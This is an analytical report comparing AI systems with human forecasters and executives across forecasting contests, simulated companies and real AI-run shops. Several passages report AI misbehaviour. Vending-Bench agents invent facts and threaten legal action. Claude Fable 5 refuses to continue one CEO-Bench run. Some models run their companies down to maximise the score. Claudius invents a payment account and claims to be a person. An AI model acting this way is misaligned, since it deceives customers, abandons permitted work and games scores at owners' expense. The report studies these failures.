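On the first two measures, the best model was far ahead. Its lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Comparing the best of about twenty models with the best of only three people also favours the models. On a second set of 26 projects, which only the models ranked, their correlations were slightly lower, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro again did well. Claude models came near the bottom in the main tournament despite scoring well on most other tests, so general ability didn't guarantee good forecasts.

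On value capture, the crowd of managers did about as well as the leading models, although its full ranking of the projects was barely better than random. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the top five took about 88% of all the money, so an investor has to find those five and can ignore the order of the rest. The models had a large lead over the three trained investors on this measure. One project raised two fifths of the top five's money, so a single lucky pick can raise a score a lot.

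When Csaszar and colleagues averaged Gemini's rankings with those of the best investor, the correlation was 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. People and AI might still do better by working together, since they didn't share their reasoning in the tournament. But in an experiment by Kanis and co-authors, which the paper cites, people who used a language model while making strategic forecasts weren't reliably more accurate.

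The tournament can't show how AI compares with the best human strategists, because nobody knows where these three investors would rank among professionals. The campaigns closed within weeks, and a project can raise a lot of money and then fail to deliver its product. With only short summaries to go on, people also lost their usual advantage of being able to meet the founders and try a prototype. No one had to come up with a new product, so the results don't answer Felin and Holweg's objection about original ideas, as Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge.

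### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test comparing AI systems with superforecasters. Half of a system's score comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and interest rates. The other half comes from market questions, which the institute takes from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events, though some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, resemble dataset questions.

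AI systems have caught up quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). In April 2026 the superforecasters still led on market questions by roughly 0.039 to 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July a system from Cassi AI had overtaken them on market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On the combined score, systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

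"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI systems are more likely to have matched superforecasters than to have overtaken them, and warns that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The newest AI systems have answered different questions from the superforecasters, so the institute has to adjust for how hard the questions were.

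Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objects that these people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market's forecasts. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the AI system dipped below 90%. The bank did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score for that one decision was better by little more than 0.01.

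A more serious problem is that systems can copy the current market price, which ForecastBench can show them. GPT-4.5 repeated it almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the price on market questions, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system came close. The market questions may therefore show mainly that both are about as good as the market, not how well either would do without it.

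### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best AI systems, known as bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots score

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

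using the probabilities that each side gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots 49%, the bots score about −20. The averages come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
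| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027. But four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, much worse than the best ten.

On 5 September 2026 a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone, ahead of hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A bot by the company Preseen had come third in the spring cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Its author, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches, and the Hindustan Times also notes that the entrants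 aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The questions covered at most four months and included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

Some AI forecasters have made money as well. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many others tried the same and lost their money.

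### Are people already near the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple software. The accuracy results so far don't contradict this, since the best AI systems roughly match the best human teams and nobody has shown that they are clearly better. Metaculus mixes geopolitics with economics, technology and sport, so its overall scores don't test the prediction exactly.

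If people were already near the limit of what anyone can foresee, AI would catch up with them and then stop improving. Two seasons of scores near zero are consistent with that, but also with AI being about to pass the professionals. Several more seasons should show which is right for questions that look this far ahead. A run of clearly positive scores would refute Narayanan and Kapoor, unless human teams with better software kept up.

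The superforecasters' Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions leaves little room for improvement. A perfect score is 0, and chance must account for part of the gap. A small improvement could still be valuable to a trading firm that makes thousands of bets.

The prediction looks much weaker if cost counts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, needs ten minutes and a few dollars. A human team could barely start with ten minutes and $5. A chief executive could buy a thousand AI forecasts for $5,000, instead of paying $10 million for human ones. She could then check assumptions that companies now leave unexamined, which might improve her decisions if she asked useful questions.

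### Predicting events and choosing actions

All these contests are about events that the forecasters can't influence, but an executive has to know what will happen if the company acts and if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes two harder kinds of forecast. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some event occurs, and a causal forecast gives the difference that the event makes to the outcome.

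Suppose demand for electric cars is equally likely to be strong or weak. A carmaker's board approves a new factory 80% of the time if demand is strong and 20% of the time if it is weak. Next year's sales rise with a probability of 70% if demand is strong and 30% if it is weak, and the factory, which won't open for years, makes no difference to them. Then

P(sales rise, if the board approves) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%,

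P(sales rise, if it doesn't) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%.

The conditional forecasts of 62% and 38% are both correct, but a director would be wrong to conclude that the factory caused the 24-point difference. Those forecasts also get the best possible Brier score, so practice on such questions wouldn't teach an AI system that the factory has no effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the Astral Codex Ten essay and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the essay thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. To study causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

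No study has measured how much of an executive's work depends on each kind of forecast, but Porter and Nohria's figures allow a rough guess. Outside events such as elections, interest rates and commodity prices matter most for strategy and acquisitions, which together took 25% of the chief executives' time. Another 66% went to reviewing business units, developing people, and organisational structure and culture, where the executive mainly tries to change what happens inside the company. Strategy and acquisitions also require the executive to decide what to do, and the success of an acquisition, for example, depends partly on how well the buyer combines the two companies. The AI systems that match superforecasters have therefore shown skill at predicting outside events, which supports perhaps a quarter of the job, and there is much less evidence of their skill at the rest.

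### Three years and beyond

Most of the evidence on forecasts of three years or more comes from human forecasters. Tetlock scored five-year forecasts in his 2005 book, and he and his colleagues later scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years (*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, 2023). Specialists beat other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. This suggests that expertise can improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects. However, the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and the market for electric cars changes much faster.

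There is almost no evidence on how accurately AI forecasts over long periods. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment points out that those resolved so far are mostly the shortest. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that people still have an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check. AI systems do answer long-range questions, but nobody can score those answers for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040.

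Fast-moving technology may be particularly hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In mid-2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and the essay counts this among their failures. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before and adjust slightly, which works badly when the pace of progress is changing. The return on a battery factory depends on this kind of change, so an AI executive that forecast battery technology in the same way could make the same mistake as its human rivals.

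Researchers could avoid waiting for events to happen by using models trained only on old text, such as those from the University of Zurich, and immediately scoring their forecasts of later events that have already happened. But these models have far less text to learn from than today's systems, so a poor result would be weak evidence about how well today's systems can forecast 2031.

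## How AI performs in simulated companies

In a simulated company, eight years can pass in an hour, so researchers can watch an AI system act on its forecasts and see how the company fares. Since 2024 they have put language models in charge of simulated carmakers, battery makers, vending machines and software firms. Some models have done better than MBA students. Many have bankrupted their businesses, and in one demanding test a simple fixed rule did better than every model.

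### A carmaker with a virtual board

Researchers at the University of Cambridge had 344 people run a simulated carmaker between February and July 2024, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). The players were students from Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank. heise online's *AI as boss* describes the game as a coarse model of the American car industry. The researchers then gave the same job to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

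Each round offered more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions. Players had to maximise the company's market value, which depended on sustainable growth and free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), while avoiding dismissal by a virtual board with its own targets. The researchers compared GPT-4o with only four of the human players, the top two students and two executives, according to *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), the Lowdown Blog's reproduction of their article for the *Harvard Business Review*.

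GPT-4o did better on almost every measure. It overtook the best student's market share and profitability three rounds ahead, according to Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?*. But the virtual board dismissed it sooner. Entrepreneur reported that Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, told Business Insider that GPT-4o was bad at handling "abrupt changes or changes that require a new way of thinking".

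Staying in office was half of the stated goal, so whether GPT-4o outperformed the humans depends on how much a dismissal counts. A real board that wanted steady growth might prefer the student. Four people are also too few to show much, and experience running a bank does little to prepare someone for designing cars. Mudassir founded the firm that designed the game, so he has an interest in it looking useful. The study is best read as an early sign that a language model could handle routine business decisions well but still be unprepared for a crisis.

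### Eight years at a battery maker

Allen and McDonald used Back Bay Battery, a game that business schools already teach with. The player manages a battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and supercapacitors, a newer technology, bring in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget that can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue.

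Around the fourth year of the game, foreign competitors push down prices for the established batteries, and no manager can entirely prevent the damage. Supercapacitors can replace the lost sales, but only after several years of steady research, during which they earn little. The company dismisses managers whose sales fall 50% short of the forecast in one year or stay more than 20% short for over three years. It also dismisses those who lose money three years running.

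A model might have read how to win Back Bay Battery, because teaching materials for the game are public. Allen and McDonald asked six models how to beat it, and four gave detailed and accurate advice. The researchers therefore renamed everything in the game, with the company becoming EnergyCo and the supercapacitor a "Quantum Storage Cell". After that, none of the six models could give any useful advice about the game.

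One study tested 34 models in a company simulation and compared them with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the average student. Several models from around early 2025 did better, led by OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini. The trend then reversed, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 falling below the student average. These models favoured the existing business, as Felin and Holweg's theory would predict. In one run, GPT-5 stopped research on supercapacitors because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

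The average student is a modest standard. Students earned a mean profit of $62 million over the eight years, with a standard error of $5.1 million. With 249 students, that implies a standard deviation of about $80 million, so quite a few probably lost money. A model could beat the average and still be far behind the best student. The students did have an advantage, because their course covered the threat that new technologies pose to established firms. They also played at home, and Allen and McDonald can't rule out that some of the later ones used AI.

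### How much the composite score decides

The decline after early 2025 depends partly on how the researchers added up the results. They used three: total profit, total revenue, and revenue from supercapacitors in the final year. They converted each to a scale from 0 to 1,

scaled result = (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result),

and took the average of the three. The later models did well on profit and badly on the other two.

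Two thirds of the score therefore depends on growth. The two growth measures, revenue and supercapacitor revenue, also overlap, with a correlation of 0.76 across the models' runs. The correlation between profit and supercapacitor revenue was only 0.20. As an invented example, suppose a cautious model scores 1.0 for profit, 0.3 for revenue and 0.1 for supercapacitors, while a balanced one scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The balanced model wins by 0.63 to 0.47. The cautious model would win if profit counted for more than about 53% of the score instead of a third.

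Neither the students nor the models knew about these weights. The instructions asked only for the year's decisions and didn't say whether to aim for profit or growth. Maximising profit was therefore a defensible choice, but models that did so usually left the company weaker than at the start, with a declining product and nothing to replace it, which would matter to an owner who wanted to sell in the ninth year. The score should count the company's future, but weighting its three parts equally is arbitrary, and Allen and McDonald warn against using the composite score without the separate results.

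When the researchers removed the possibility of dismissal, the later models still earned high profits and neglected supercapacitors. When told to focus on the new technology, the later models improved slightly but still scored below what the best lighter models had achieved under the original instructions. The lighter models, given the same instruction, focused on it too heavily, ran up losses and were dismissed early. So misunderstanding the goal doesn't fully explain the later models' caution. Whether that caution made them worse strategists depends on how much the company's position after year eight is worth, which the game doesn't measure.

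### Vending machines and bad clients

The models Allen and McDonald tested made eight rounds of decisions. Newer simulations require hundreds, which also tests whether a model can stick to a plan. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, an AI agent runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early models sometimes fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. Some invented facts or threatened legal action.

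Models have since become much better at it. Chen and colleagues report that in Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 over a simulated year, across five runs. But they think the task has become a weak test of long-term planning, because an agent that has found good suppliers and products can keep restocking. A wrong price also shows up in the next day's sales. Another language model plays the suppliers, and an agent can sometimes win it over with promises that no real supplier would believe.

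YC-Bench, which appeared in April 2026, makes mistakes harder to notice. The agent starts a company with $200,000 and runs it for a year by accepting jobs from clients and assigning employees to them. Roughly a third of the clients are dishonest. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet, and a missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. The dishonest clients pay well, so the agent can identify them only from its record of failures. It remembers only its last 20 turns and what it writes in a notebook.

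The notebook is worth a lot. Suppose all jobs pay the same, 32% come from dishonest clients and always fail, and all the others succeed. An agent that accepts jobs at random earns on average

0.68 − 0.32 × 0.35 = 0.57

of the advertised fee per job. One that has learned whom to avoid earns the full fee, about 76% more. Loyalty to good clients adds to this, because trust can cut the work on later jobs by up to half.

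Twelve models played three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu averaged $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven models finished below the starting sum. Half of the models took jobs from dishonest clients more often than they would have by chance, and in two thirds of the runs the model's notebook contained no list of clients to avoid. These clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies, according to He and colleagues. A human manager would probably stop working for such clients after a few failures, but no people took part, so the study can't show how the best model compares with a competent manager.

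### 500 days at NovaMind

CEO-Bench gives the agent far more to decide. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it has at the end. The run ends early if the cash falls below zero. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and a database of 19 tables to search for clues. It can also write programs to analyse the data.

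The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can find only by paying for market research. Each customer has a private limit on what she will pay and a minimum quality that she expects at each price. She subscribes if

perceived quality ≥ quality she requires at that price.

Suppose a customer will pay $12 a month for a product with a quality of at least 40, or $25 for at least 60. The product's quality is 50, so she takes the cheap plan. The agent sees the sale but not her reason for choosing that plan. It should cut costs if she can't afford the expensive plan, but improve the product if its quality is too low for her to pay more.

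Now a competitor launches something better, and her requirement for the cheap plan rises from 40 to 55. She doesn't cancel until her next monthly payment is due. By then, the agent may have spent weeks advertising a product that no longer satisfies people like her. Unhappy customers also damage the company's reputation, so new customers in related groups arrive more slowly. Research projects take an unpredictable amount of time, and news about the wider economy arrives late.

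Competitors also respond to the agent. When the agent improves the product for all customers, a rival's launch can raise customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the agent's accumulated improvement. Three launches that each removed 35% of the remaining lead would leave about 27% of the original. Improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on these, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt every time.

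Chen and colleagues ran sixteen models three times each. The table shows some of the results, using each model's best run.

| Manager | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
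| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0 | 3 |

Only the top three models ended any run with more money than they started with. Scoring models by their best run overstates how well the erratic ones perform. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs, so its average was about $3.8 million. GPT-5.5 reached $6.6 million in its best run, then lost nearly all of it. Fable 5's score may partly reflect another model's work. Chen and colleagues noted on the project's website in June 2026 that one of its runs had stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 had sometimes stepped in during the other two.

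The best runs show planning. Fable 5 spent heavily at first and was down to about $626,000 by day 30 before its investments paid off. It wrote programs that projected its cash under several assumptions about how many customers would leave. The weaker Opus 4.7 reacted to uncertainty by cutting its spending and waiting, and its money slowly ran out.

CEO-Bench's score can also reward a manager for living off the existing business, which Back Bay Battery penalises. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 each built up a large customer base, collected the payments and let the business decline until no customers were left, well before day 500. That is sensible if only the final cash counts, but few owners would want it, because a real company with $11 million and no customers is worth little more than $11 million.

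### Losing to a simple rule

The rule that beat every model in CEO-Bench uses no language model and hardly adapts. It charges $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans and serves a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to those customers. It buys more computing capacity when usage grows. It does no market research, never negotiates and ignores social media.

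Fable 5 multiplied its money more than twelvefold, which would look brilliant without this comparison. But a company following the rule did even better in this simulated market by choosing one good group of customers and investing in it steadily. None of the models matched it, despite their analysis, forecasting and changes of plan. Simple rules also beat Tetlock's experts, and the result fits Barak's preference for simple strategies.

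But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule on the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulation's chance events) as the models, and reported the best. If each attempt were an independent draw from the same bell curve, the best of 24 would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best of three only about 0.8. The rule also took its advertising channel from the simulator's settings, which the models had to work out from sales data. A fairer test would choose the rule in some simulated markets and run it in others. The result shows that a good simple strategy existed and that no model found a better one, but not that someone who knew as little as the models would have found it.

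Chen and colleagues also estimate that a perfect manager could end with about $2.2 billion, much more than the models or the rule, but this seems far too high. The estimate assumes that the company, which starts with only $1 million, begins ten research projects on the first day at a total cost of $9.2 million. It also assumes a general development budget of $40,000 a day, which alone would use up the starting cash in 25 days. The researchers call it a rough calculation, not a strategy anyone could carry out. A manager who served more than one of the 26 groups well could probably beat $15.8 million, but nobody knows by how much.

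### Eight rivals in one market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has AI systems compete against each other, instead of against a set of equations as in CEO-Bench. Eight companies each start with $500,000 in cash and compete for the same customers for 500 days. Every week, their managers set prices, order stock and divide money between marketing, research and service, without seeing each other's accounts. The score is the company's final cash plus what its leftover stock would sell for, minus its value at the start.

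A company's share of the customers depends on how attractive its offer is compared with everyone else's. In a simplified version of the model, each offer has a weight, and a customer picks it with probability

weight of the offer / (sum of all weights + weight of buying nothing).

If all eight companies and the option of buying nothing have a weight of 1, each company gets a ninth of the customers, or 11.1%. If only one company doubles its weight, it gets 20%. If all eight do, each gets 11.8%. So an improvement that nearly doubles one company's sales becomes almost worthless once its rivals have also paid for it.

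The eight models played in nine line-ups, each with three random seeds. In eight of the line-ups, a fixed rule replaced one model.

| Manager | Average score (thousand dollars) | Bankruptcy rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +117 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8 | 0% |
| Rule-based baseline | −47 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 13% |
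| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 13% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 38% |

Three models beat the rule, though Qwen's small profit turned into a loss in one of the repeated runs. The other five had lower average scores than the rule, although DeepSeek V4 Flash earned about $14,000 more than the rule did when it took over the same company. Yan and colleagues chose the rule in a separate search, which is fairer to the models than CEO-Bench's method. But they chose it for a market of nine companies and used it in markets of eight, so it may not be the best rule for the contest. The contest also left out Anthropic's strongest models and had no human participants.

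The study also measured how each manager affected its rivals, by comparing results from the full field of eight models with results when the rule replaced one of them. Astra's company earned $116,000 more than it did under the rule, and its rivals each earned $50,000 more on average. Sol's company earned $132,000 more than under the rule, but its rivals each earned $32,000 less. Sol spent more on marketing and took more customers, while Astra repeatedly trimmed stock and unused capacity. Astra has the higher average score across all the line-ups, but Sol gained slightly more over the rule in this comparison, so which of them is the better executive depends partly on the competitors.

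### What the simulations leave out

Simulated companies test how a manager allocates money and, in a limited way, how it chooses markets and responds to shocks. CEO-Bench also includes price negotiations with large customers. None of the games tests whom the manager would appoint to run a division, the decision most often regretted by the chief executives in Porter and Nohria's research. In YC-Bench, the agent can't hire or dismiss anyone. Simulated employees don't hide bad news or resign because they dislike the boss, so the games provide no evidence on whether people would follow an AI executive.

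They also leave little room for new ideas. CEO-Bench represents the product only as a quality score, because Chen and colleagues know of no reliable way to judge a proposal for a different kind of product. An agent can improve NovaMind's software but can't decide to sell something else. It also can't raise money from investors, and it never has to deal with regulators or a security breach.

Every simulation contains its designers' theory of business, and a high score shows that a model can succeed if that theory is true. It doesn't establish that the theory fits a particular company. Back Bay Battery, for example, teaches that established firms should invest early in a new technology, and in the game that technology can pay off. A manager who has learned this theory knows roughly how to win. In a real industry, the new technology may never work, and a cautious manager who refused to fund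 it may turn out to be right.

This will matter more if developers train models on such games. Barak and Edelman objected that nobody can run thousands of companies for years to find out which strategies succeed, but it is possible to run thousands of simulated ones. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost about $265 in computing fees, so 23,000 runs would cost about $6 million, which a large AI company could afford. A model trained on that many runs would probably become very good at running NovaMind, but its results there would not show whether any of that skill would carry over to a real software company.

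There is even less evidence comparing AI with people. The human players in these studies were students and the managers of one bank, and the bank managers faced only GPT-4o. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article published by INSEAD, describes an experiment in which a human board and a board of AI agents discussed the same business case. That is closer to advising a company than to running one for several simulated years. None of the simulations compares a leading 2026 model with experienced chief executives, so they can't show which performs better, or by how much.

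### Why the results don't form a trend

Comparing final cash with starting cash across these studies can't show whether AI is improving over time, because the studies use different games. Claude Opus 4.6 multiplied its starting cash by 6.4 on average in YC-Bench in April 2026, while its successor, Opus 4.7, ended its best run in CEO-Bench with 7% of its starting cash. Comparing these results directly would make the newer model look about 90 times worse.

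The software around the model also affects the score. Chen and colleagues gave each model a simple set of tools and cleared its memory every week, except for a file of notes. When they instead ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their developers' own programming tools, Claude Code and Codex, both models took fewer actions per simulated day and earned much less. A model may therefore score differently in two studies even if the simulated companies are identical.

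Comparisons within one simulation are safer, but they can still mislead. In CEO-Bench, the best run improved from $71,000 with Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million with Opus 4.8. Luck could account for a good part of that improvement, because each model had only three runs and results for the same model range from bankruptcy to millions. In Back Bay Battery, newer models did worse than older ones. Many more runs support that finding, but it depends on a score that gives growth twice the weight of profit.

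Beating a simple rule means something different in each study. YC-Bench's rule accepts the best-paid job on offer and puts every employee on it, which leads it to the dishonest clients. CEO-Bench's rule is the best of 24 and has built-in information about which advertising works. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run in CEO-Bench finished $4.4 million behind the rule, while in CEO Arena it finished an average of $146,000 ahead of that study's rule.

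## AI in real businesses, in charge and as an adviser

Since 2025 a few companies have let AI agents run small real businesses, where the agents face problems missing from simulations, such as customers who beg for discounts and staff who turn up late. Nobody ran the same shops with a human manager, so these trials can't measure how AI managers compare with human ones. But they give a good idea of which mistakes AI managers make, and which of those mistakes better tools and newer models can prevent.

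### A fridge in an office

In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, reordered goods and answered customers on the office messaging system. Its instructions were to make a profit. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents with real money, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler.

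Claudius lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others wanted one too, it bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. Someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could take one for free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

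Claudius also gave discounts to people who pressed for them. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff, it agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. An ordinary shopkeeper would have avoided most of these losses without being a skilled strategist. Claudius was better at finding suppliers of unusual goods, and it took up a suggestion to sell by pre-order. But overnight on 31 March it began to claim that it was a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

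### Newer models and more rules

Anthropic thought better tools and instructions could fix many of these failures, and tried them in a second phase, described in *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on 4.5. It had customer records, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

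One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Its prices rose and its customers waited longer, but it could now keep its promises.

Adding an AI boss worked less well. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop earned nothing on the sales it refunded or credited. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash's figure for the gap to its own revenue target was off by $64.

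Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so Cash was a poor check on Claudius. The copies in Patel's company would be poor checks on each other for the same reason.

Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, and customers had grown tired of asking for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from more capable models. Customers who still tried to trick the agents often succeeded. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, journalists talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to *Il Sole 24 Ore*.

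### A gift shop and a café

Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The company still went on to larger businesses, and in April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store, and the Humans Behind Her* (2026). Luna chose the products and prices, dealt with suppliers and hired the staff.

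KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, only $60,000 of the budget was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found no other customers there on a sunny weekday afternoon. It isn't clear whether the rent comes out of Luna's budget, but if it does, five months of rent would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 drop. The founders also made the shop's most expensive and least reversible commitment, the lease. Luna chose what to sell but had no control over whether San Francisco had enough demand for another gift shop.

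The café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm the same month has had similar trouble. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reported in May that the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, though much of the spending was on setup. Its manager, an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, had obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating. It had also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu needed.

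These shops test how well an AI chooses staff, which the simulations left out. For the café, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). In August Luna decided to dismiss an employee, Barmann (2026) reported in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*. According to Slashdot's summary, the reasons were lateness, leaving the shop unattended and charging snacks to the shop's card. Most managers would have done the same, so the dismissal is little evidence of good judgement. If Luna hired the employee, that was a mistake. One of the remaining assistants called Luna a "decent manager" because it was flexible about time off, but he also felt that he was more or less running the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist.

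### Skyfall's three companies

Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco, has bought existing businesses. Its founders first tested AI agents in a theme-park game, where people did several times better than the leading language models. In July 2026 the company announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and double that business's revenue within six months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*).

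By 9 November, Skyfall AI owned three businesses, all run by a network of AI agents called Steve. Skyfall reported that monthly revenue at the first had grown 2.3-fold over the last quarter. Revenue at the second had fallen for five years. Skyfall said it had stabilised, but Stanciuc adds that it was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought the business. Steve had been running the third for only a week.

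By Skyfall's figures, the first business has already met the target, but Skyfall withholds the businesses' names and reports revenue, not profit. For example, if Steve raised monthly revenue from $10,000 to $22,800 by spending an extra $15,000 a month on advertising, the business would be $2,200 a month worse off, at least until the new customers had paid for longer. Skyfall had also run the first two businesses on Steve for little more than two months, so part of a quarter's growth may have come before Steve started. A new human owner with money to spend might have done as well.

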